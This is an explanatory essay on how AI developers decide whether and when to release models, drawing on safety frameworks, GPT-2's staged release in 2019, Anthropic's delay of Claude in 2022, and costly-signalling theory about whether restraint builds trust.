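# Safety before commerce in AI model releases, and whether holding models back builds trust

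## What a release decision is, and what is claimed for holding a model back

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable models make several such choices a year, largely under rules they wrote themselves. Some people argue that safety should settle each choice before commercial considerations enter. They often add that a company gains the trust of regulators and customers by withholding a finished model from general use, either for a time or indefinitely. Critics reply that a company that waits merely gives up the market to its competitors.

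The dispute goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating program, in four sizes over nine months. By 2026 the largest companies were withholding finished models. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now".

### The range of options

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. The usual classification, from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. At several of these levels, the developer also chooses whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Four positions matter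 most for an argument about safety.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | All use, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Restricted release | Selected, vetted organisations | Access, though not what partners have already learned |
| General availability on the developer's servers | Any paying customer or member of the public | Access, though not the outputs that users already hold |
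| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing, once others hold copies |

Withholding a model from customers removes only the risks that come from customers, because the company may still deploy it internally to write code or run experiments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that developing and testing more capable models internally brings growing risks.

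In a restricted release, the developer picks the users. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes Google's Fairwind programme, which offers a cybersecurity model to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that maintain widely used software. The developer can revoke this access, but it cannot always tell whether a partner is sharing a password or a screen. Vetting works much less well when partners receive the model itself. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its maker, Stability AI, began with hosted access and planned to publish the model later, but somebody leaked it after twelve days.

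General availability usually means that the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests, close accounts, or replace the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected deployers because the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats most biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as fairly low-stakes, arguing that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale. That holds for harms that build up slowly, but switching a model off does not stop an attacker from exploiting a software flaw they have already found with it.

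Open weights are the clear case of a release that nobody can undo. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has the file can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of such models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites this recommendation to show how much harder it can be to use a model than to download it.

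Developers can also use a staged release, moving along this range in steps with a review between steps. They do not always make the choice alone. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer.

### Safety frameworks, and two readings of "safety first"

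Most of the leading companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks, which followed an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

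Under a framework, a company generally picks a kind of severe harm, defines a capability threshold at which a model could contribute to it, tests each new model against the threshold, and requires stronger safeguards, or a halt, if the model reaches it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before any external deployment. A model reaches the further Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI commits to halting development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, while others treat it as one of a series of points at which to add precautions.

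"Safety first" can mean two things in such a system. On the strong reading, the company fixes an acceptable level of risk in advance and launches only once the evidence puts the remaining risk below it, regardless of expected revenue. On the weak reading, safety is one of several considerations, and a large enough advantage can outweigh the danger. The strong reading still allows some risk, so someone has to choose the acceptable level. Commercial interests can therefore still affect the decision if the company sets that level generously or revises it when a launch is near.

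OpenAI's wording is close to the strong reading. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two provisions weaken this commitment. First, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Second, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, so the person responsible for the company's revenue also accepts the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a launch, though the board of directors can reverse the decision.

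Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to the weak reading. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, and describes its aim as "balancing safety with innovation". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company considers whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. Those are public benefits rather than profit, so someone could accept this trade-off and still reject any trade between safety and revenue. But the two are hard to separate, because the same executives estimate both and a popular product raises both estimates.

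### The case for the strong reading

John Waller, who works for a security services firm, argues in SiliconANGLE's *AI constraints must come before deployment, not after* (2026) that a company should establish that its safeguards match a model's abilities before it decides to deploy. He says market forces that reward speed push most organisations to do this in the opposite order.

Economics supplies a reason to distrust the company's own balance sheet. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. Commey writes a laboratory's payoff from a release policy as

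U = π − χJ

where π is profit, J is the total harm over time (discounted, so that later harm counts for less), and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. Suppose that launching now, instead of after three more months of work on safeguards, would bring an extra $1 billion in profit and add $5 billion in expected harm. A company with χ at one tenth counts $500 million against the billion and launches. It waits only if χ is above one fifth. Weak liability law keeps χ low, and the strong reading deals with the problem by taking π out of the decision altogether.

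Another argument for holding a model back is that a company can still release it later, but cannot withdraw published weights if a danger comes to light. This argument is weaker for hosted models, where it depends on how quickly a user could do lasting damage.

Solaiman observed that developers are likely to understand a new system best, but that one organisation rarely has the expertise to foresee its wider effects. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get out of it, which is a reason to leave a safety margin. If the developer, which has the most information, does not act on it, outsiders will struggle to do so in time.

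They also have few tools. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own. European guidance asks them to give reasons for deploying a model, and California has a statute, SB 53, to which Anthropic responds in separate compliance documents. Even so, Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary and says that third-party oversight would probably be better. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among the two companies' own staff, which drew more attention to whether companies should hold this power at all.

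### The case against it

Delaying a release also harms people outside the company. A model that could help patients or find flaws in hospital software does neither while it is held back. Under the strong reading, these losses carry no weight once a model fails the safety test, however large they are. A defender of the weak reading can fairly ask why a death from delay should count for less than a death from misuse. The best reply appeals to the scale and permanence of the harm a release could cause, so it applies much better to catastrophic risks than to ordinary ones.

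Restriction also concentrates access. Solaiman warned that a closed path to commercial use can concentrate power in a few well-resourced organisations, which then decide who else may benefit. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and a company's hold on its customers, whether or not it makes anybody safer, so a laboratory may prefer more restriction than the public interest warrants. A decision to hold a model back therefore does not prove that the laboratory put safety first.

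The objection that companies press hardest concerns rivals. Withholding a model helps only until the people it is meant to stop can get much the same capability from another model or by another route. In cybersecurity tests that Commey cites, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in its tests from January to September 2025. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 partly for this reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Agreements among the leading developers do not fully solve this because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes, they do not bind other laboratories.

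The argument is stronger against indefinite withholding than against a delay. Four months is long enough to fix a lot of software, if the right people have the model and use the time. The published lag is only a rough guide because it compares release dates, not how soon a particular attacker could use a substitute. Because the argument suits anyone who wants to launch, there is reason to ask for evidence that a specific rival is close.

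Another objection is that even if a model is dangerous, withholding it is the wrong remedy. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton argued in November 2026 that the lag between internal and public models reduces transparency and intensifies the race between companies, and proposed that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. On this view, a company that withholds a model but keeps using it to build the next one gains a hidden advantage.

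### Three claims about trust

In its framework, OpenAI says it seeks the trust of "the public, governments, and our industry peers." The claim that restraint builds trust can likewise be divided by audience, into claims about regulators, customers and rival developers. Each claim requires evidence of a trust effect, meaning a change in how that audience treats the company because it held a model back. Praise alone is not evidence of a trust effect, and neither is a good year after a delay, since the delay may not have caused it.

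Holding a model back is evidence of a company's sincerity when it is a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. Analysts later argued that Anthropic sent such a signal when it held back its chatbot Claude in 2022. A company that lacks the computing power to serve a model to everyone gives up little by withholding it, so the decision is weak evidence of sincerity. Critics made this charge about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*. Judging the charge would require knowing how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had at the time.

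Good evidence that holding a model back had built trust with regulators would be an official who accepts the company's word on matters where they demand proof from a comparable firm, and who cites the earlier restraint as the reason. Faster approval of a later model or lighter conditions would count. A meeting with ministers would not, because governments take an interest in any company with a powerful model, and a frightening announcement attracts attention whether or not anyone trusts the company. Restraint requested by a government is even weaker evidence, because it shows compliance and the company might otherwise have released the model.

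Customers' motives are harder to judge, since customers rarely explain a purchase. The claim that holding a model back builds trust would gain support if buyers chose the company that had waited over a rival with an equally good and equally priced product, and if the preference were strongest among those with most to lose from an unsafe model, such as banks and hospitals. Rising sales alone could have other causes. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, expressed sympathy with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and in the same passage called Fable, the guarded version of Mythos that went on public sale two months later, very impressive. Sales could have risen because of publicity, because the product was better, or because scarcity makes people want what they cannot yet have.

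The claim about rivals is that one company's restraint makes it easier for others to wait. Showing this would take a competitor that had a finished model, could serve it and faced no government pressure, but still delayed its launch or strengthened its safeguards after the first company did so. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon nearly six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It might have been following Anthropic's example, but it might equally have found similar dangers in its own tests or run short of chips. A company's example can also encourage less restraint. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the worry that other companies would use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

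## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release of a language model

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but said it would not publish the full version. OpenAI was then a research laboratory with hardly any customers, and AI researchers normally posted their trained models online for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that GPT-2 was trained simply to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more by adding one predicted word after another. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

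### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. It said it was worried that the model would be misused for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

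Shevlane's Oxford dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports a senior OpenAI employee's account of other motives for the decision. Colleagues had urged him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. He also described the decision as partly symbolic, because OpenAI expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted to start changing publication habits early. Then, in January 2019, Google researchers mentioned long, realistic articles as a possible use of a similar system. OpenAI expected Google to release such work in the usual way and wanted to frame the public discussion first.

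In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second of GPT-2's four versions, which differ in their number of parameters, or weights. OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters in the smaller versions, and the table gives the corrected figures.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
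|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on its findings and a model agreement for sharing systems with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

When it decided on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use each size, how much demand there was for good purposes, whether anyone had misused the smaller model, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than its predecessor, but thought that many groups could already build an equivalent. Within three months, therefore, other groups' ability to build similar models was affecting the release schedule.

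### What OpenAI learned between stages

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In a later Cornell survey, text from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

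OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That argument is fair for the last step alone, but a developer who considers only what the next step adds could reach a dangerous model through a series of small increases. The scores also don't measure how many attempts each model needs to produce a usable article. A larger model that needed fewer attempts would help a propagandist, even if readers found the best articles from both models equally convincing.

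Detection worked less well than the headline figures suggest. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. The gap matters because most articles are genuine. If 1% of a million articles are machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in every six flagged articles will be genuine. If the detector is right 99.9% of the time for both kinds of article, the proportion falls to about one in eleven. OpenAI concluded that detectors should be combined with human judgement and data about where a text came from. It published its detector anyway, while acknowledging that this would help adversaries evade it.

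By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This was limited reassurance because OpenAI, as it acknowledged in general terms, could not see what people did with a model on their own computers. It also had not yet published the version that worried it most.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that misuse was at least possible. It further trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after someone had retrained the model on a particular kind of text. Cornell was the fourth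 partner. OpenAI's internal research was limited at first. According to the employee Shevlane interviewed, a colleague warned in April that the laboratory had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release.

### How long the delay lasted

Other groups could soon build similar models. In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model they had started work on only in April. It was designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team held back the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching for their names.

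In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and intended to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours and used about $43,000 worth of free computing time from Google. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him to explain the risks, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then changed his mind. The researcher thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that a habit of waiting when a developer asked for time would matter for later systems. Leahy withheld his model, which turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.

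OpenAI noted on 20 August that nobody had yet published a language model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University published one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, states that the students had no previous experience of language modelling and estimates the computing cost at about $50,000. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait over a month could have done it for less than $10,000. On standard tests, their model scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. The students had also built a substitute for the training data that OpenAI withheld. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

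In September the software company Salesforce published a model that was slightly larger than the full GPT-2 and easier for users to steer, and the Grover team released its largest version. The public therefore had good substitutes for the full GPT-2 during the last two months or so that OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give others a complete example of a staged release, which by then was most of the benefit the delay could still provide.

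Shevlane calls the episode a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. The delay depended on the least cooperative group with enough skill and money to build such a model. OpenAI could persuade some groups to hold back, but it had to find them first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. The Brown students had emailed technical questions to GPT-2's authors and received no answer, and they never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team.

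The way OpenAI withheld the model also gave people reasons to copy it. The Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get the access they needed. Leahy said the apparent danger made the project more attractive. Google had a commercial reason to help. According to Gokaslan, it wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its specialised chips, though it asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. More access for researchers might have given OpenAI more time, but with a greater risk that somebody would leak the weights.

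These months are a poor guide to later models because GPT-2 was cheap enough for a student with a sponsor to reproduce, and OpenAI had published much of the method. Its successor, GPT-3, took at least ten times as much computation to train.

### Publicity and lost access

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. They pointed out that GPT-2 used familiar methods and improved only modestly on earlier systems. One mocked the idea that a gain of 0.8 points on a standard test of word prediction had made a model dangerous. OpenAI could hardly avoid the suspicion. As Shevlane observes, a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous also implies that it has made a breakthrough. University researchers, who already felt that companies took too much credit for shared advances, were the most suspicious.

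Clark replied, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI did not naively expect to stop bad actors by holding back one model, but that someone had to start the conversation. The interviews offer some support for this. The employee who described the decision to Shevlane said that he and his colleagues had expected an awful response, which is odd if they were seeking admiration from their peers. They could still have wanted attention from everyone else. OpenAI had let journalists try GPT-2 before other scientists could, and several researchers resented that.

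The complaint about access was stronger. Apart from a few partners, researchers had to wait for each version along with the general public. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or any control over how it generated text. He thought withholding was the greatest danger, because researchers would have no defences when attackers built their own models. Grover provided some evidence for this, since versions of it were good at recognising text Grover had generated. But a detector protects people only if websites run it and readers care about the result. An OpenAI employee also argued that disinformation specialists knew more than AI researchers about how GPT-2 might affect politics.

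Opinion outside OpenAI was divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop and argued that faked photographs lost most of their power once people knew how easy they were to make. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Photoshop argument is compatible with a short delay, since people need time to become sceptical.

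### Whose trust changed

OpenAI didn't need a licence to release GPT-2 and had little to sell, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether holding a model back builds trust with regulators or customers. OpenAI testified to the US Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, but that is not evidence of trust.

The staged release had its clearest effect on other developers. Hugging Face, a company otherwise committed to publishing its models, said in May that it would not release a larger GPT-2 until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated. NVIDIA published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. No government had asked these companies to wait, so OpenAI's example probably influenced them.

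That influence did not require much trust in OpenAI's judgement. AI21 wrote that it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The senior OpenAI employee believed that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft also kept large language models private. Google cited safety and bias, but both companies had commercial reasons to withhold a valuable model.

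Among academic researchers, OpenAI probably lost more trust than it gained. Leahy is a partial exception, because he had assumed that the company was hoarding information out of greed but dropped this view after talking with its staff. Much of the press was amused by the end of the year. On the day the full model came out, The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), with a headline that continued "It's out now". Commentators still bring up GPT-2 when a developer withholds a model, as they often did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI's original wording was more hesitant than people remember, but a company cannot control how others repeat its warnings.

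### From model sizes to groups of users

In 2019 a staged release meant publishing a weaker model before a stronger one. For hosted models, the term now usually means giving a few users access before opening it to many, sometimes with certain functions switched off at first. OpenAI used both methods with GPT-2, sharing the two largest versions with selected partners from May while the public had only the smaller ones.

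The change affects what a developer can learn. Releasing a small model shows the developer how the public uses it, but the developer has to guess how people would use a stronger one. Testing the full model with a few users avoids that guess, but those users may miss things that a larger group would try. In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. People outside the company began using it to guide programs that create pictures, a use that one employee told Shevlane had not been high on OpenAI's list. With either method, the developer needs time to study the results. Solaiman notes that there is no standard interval between stages, although serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

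When a developer releases a model to some users before others, the choice of users also matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who receives early access. Otherwise, outside auditors might fear that the developer would cut them off for publishing unflattering results. OpenAI's partners in 2019 were vulnerable to that pressure because OpenAI had approved their projects and set the terms for using the model.

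## Claude in 2022: holding back a chatbot as a signal to others

In 2022 Anthropic built a chatbot called Claude and decided not to release it. The company was just over a year old and had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led research at OpenAI when it produced GPT-2 and left with six colleagues in late 2020. OpenAI launched a similar product, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

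### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic first explained its decision in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that same March. The company had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Anthropic also said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do.

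Amodei later put more weight on competition. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo dates the decision to hold Claude back to the summer of 2022 and reports that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic continued its internal safety tests in the meantime. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei said that an arms race might not have left enough time to build such systems safely, and that Anthropic "waited until someone else" had released a chatbot.

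OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because of what users might do with it. Anthropic was mainly worried about how other developers would react to Claude. Once a rival had launched, most of its reason for waiting was gone, and it could release Claude without first having to fix a particular danger in the model.

Amodei thinks the world "probably gained a few months". By Perrigo's account, ChatGPT came out about three months after the decision to hold Claude back, but the gain could have been longer if Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude soon after training it in the spring. Both estimates assume that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, and that Claude had no effect on OpenAI while Anthropic kept it private. Some commentators on AI safety forums doubted the second assumption. One suggested that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because somebody at the company had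 seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but put the chance of this at only about 30%.

### Why talk is cheap

Any company can say it puts safety first. Investors, recruits and regulators like to hear it, so a company has much the same reason to say it whether or not it means it. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Quek (2020) describes the general problem that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when their listeners know they have an incentive to bluff. A costly signal is more credible because someone who was bluffing would lose too much by sending it.

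Suppose that a company would lose revenue R by delaying a launch, and that the trust it earned by waiting would be worth B in easier fundraising, better recruits and friendlier regulators. An insincere company waits only if B is greater than R. A sincere company also places a value S on the harm that the delay prevents, so it waits if B + S is greater than R. The delay tells the two apart only when

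B < R < B + S

Suppose trust is worth $500 million to either of two companies, and the sincere one also values the prevented harm at $400 million. If waiting costs $800 million, the sincere company waits and the insincere one launches. If waiting costs only $300 million, both wait, and an observer can't tell which is sincere. If it costs $1 billion, both launch, so an observer can't conclude from a launch that a company doesn't care about safety.

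Scholars of international relations had long recognised two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek identified two more by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What keeping its word changes | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing | Building large facilities for testing models |
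| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |
| Instalment costs | Later | Nothing | Paying for continuing checks on AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later, if at all | The sender avoids the cost | Promising in public to test models |

The AI examples come from *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Quek's own examples are mostly military. When a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. To illustrate reducible costs, Quek also notes that a threat to move out is more believable from someone who has already packed their bags, because packing takes effort now but saves effort later if they leave. Tied hands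 work through the penalty for breaking a promise, such as public embarrassment, so a sender who keeps the promise faces no such penalty.

Instalment costs are weaker than sunk costs in one way, because the sender may be able to stop paying them. A few are inescapable, as when dismantling a base would cost more than maintaining it. Otherwise, Quek argues, the sender may also need to tie its hands, for instance by publicly promising to keep paying.

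Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about an invented country that threatened war over some territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a signal costing 2 was no more convincing than a free one, but a signal costing 10 was. Only reducible costs made a difference at 2. Judging a threat between imaginary countries is very different from judging a software company's restraint, but if the pattern carries over, a modest sacrifice by a developer probably won't convince anyone.

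### *Decoding Intentions* and the quarrel at OpenAI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover. They thought the delay showed that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged. In their view, Anthropic was trying to promote norms of responsible release and did not expect to recover the money by gaining market share.

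They contrasted this with OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, when the company also published a "system card" that described the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. The three authors judged the card less successful as a signal of commitment to safety. One reason, according to the theory, is that OpenAI did not have to give up any sales to publish it, although a frank account of a model's faults takes staff time and may embarrass the company.

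Toner was also a director of OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her that the report put the company at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. According to Futurism, which cites an email seen by the New York Times, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased some passages better, and explained that she had been writing for academics.

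Toner said in an interview that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, which was already seriously discussing firing him (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the interview. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar account from the New Yorker, whose source said Altman had set directors against one another. The board fired him in November 2023. He returned within five days, after many employees threatened to leave, and Toner resigned.

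The report did not cause the dismissal by itself. Toner has consistently blamed a longer pattern of dishonesty, including in a deposition during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). One of her complaints was about the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not told its board about beforehand. Toner learned of it from Twitter.

Altman's reaction suggests he thought an unfavourable comparison with Anthropic could hurt OpenAI while a regulator was investigating it. That is a sign that reputations for safety had some value, but not evidence that the regulator trusted Anthropic more.

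### How strong the signal was

Holding back a model without announcing it is a poor signal at the time, because outsiders can't learn from a sacrifice they can't see. Anthropic did not publicly explain the delay until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. Hugging Face and AI21 could follow OpenAI's example in 2019 because OpenAI announced what it was doing, but nobody could follow Anthropic's in the same way. The silence does make it less likely that Anthropic was looking for public applause. It was also hard to avoid, because announcing a remarkable chatbot might have started the race that the delay was meant to prevent.

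The size of the sacrifice is uncertain too. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told the podcast that it was "very commercially expensive" and probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Both judgements rely on hindsight. Whether the decision showed sincerity depends on what Anthropic expected to lose in the summer of 2022, when no company had yet shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune. But a firm of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users.

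A reputation for caution was also valuable to Anthropic. Some of its earliest money came from investors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried, who also identified with the movement, invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency firm FTX. In the inequality above, B was large and R was unclear, so a company that cared only about money could conceivably have made the same choice. Amodei's later remarks do not settle this, since he has an interest in describing the sacrifice as large.

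*Decoding Intentions* may also have put the delay in the wrong category. Jack Clark, who defended the staged release of GPT-2 at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". If customers later pay more because they trust Anthropic, the company recovers some of what it gave up, and the delay looks more like a reducible cost. The delay could still be sincere, but the claim that Anthropic accepted a loss it had no prospect of recovering would be weaker.

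The greatest difficulty is that holding back a model now may not show how a company will behave later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and conclude that sunk and instalment costs would do this badly. An aggressive state would accept them too if it expected a large enough prize later, because costs it must bear whatever it does later do not change what it will want to do once it is powerful. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to companies. A developer that intended to lead the market in 2024 could still have waited a few months in 2022, particularly if waiting helped it raise money.

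Patell and Guest add that a sender's aims can change, so even an honest signal can become outdated. By the middle of 2024, Anthropic had about 500 employees and had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Amodei expected the next generation of models to cost around $1 billion each to train, so the company would soon need far more money. The delay is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders were worried about a race in 2022, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave under these later pressures.

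### The belief that Anthropic would not lead

Even so, Perrigo found that many in the AI safety community considered Amodei more credible than other executives because Anthropic had held Claude back. There is less evidence that the delay influenced officials. Amodei testified to US senators in July 2023, but Altman had given similar warnings, and Perrigo credits ChatGPT with getting regulators' attention. If so, ChatGPT's launch did more than the delay to make governments listen.

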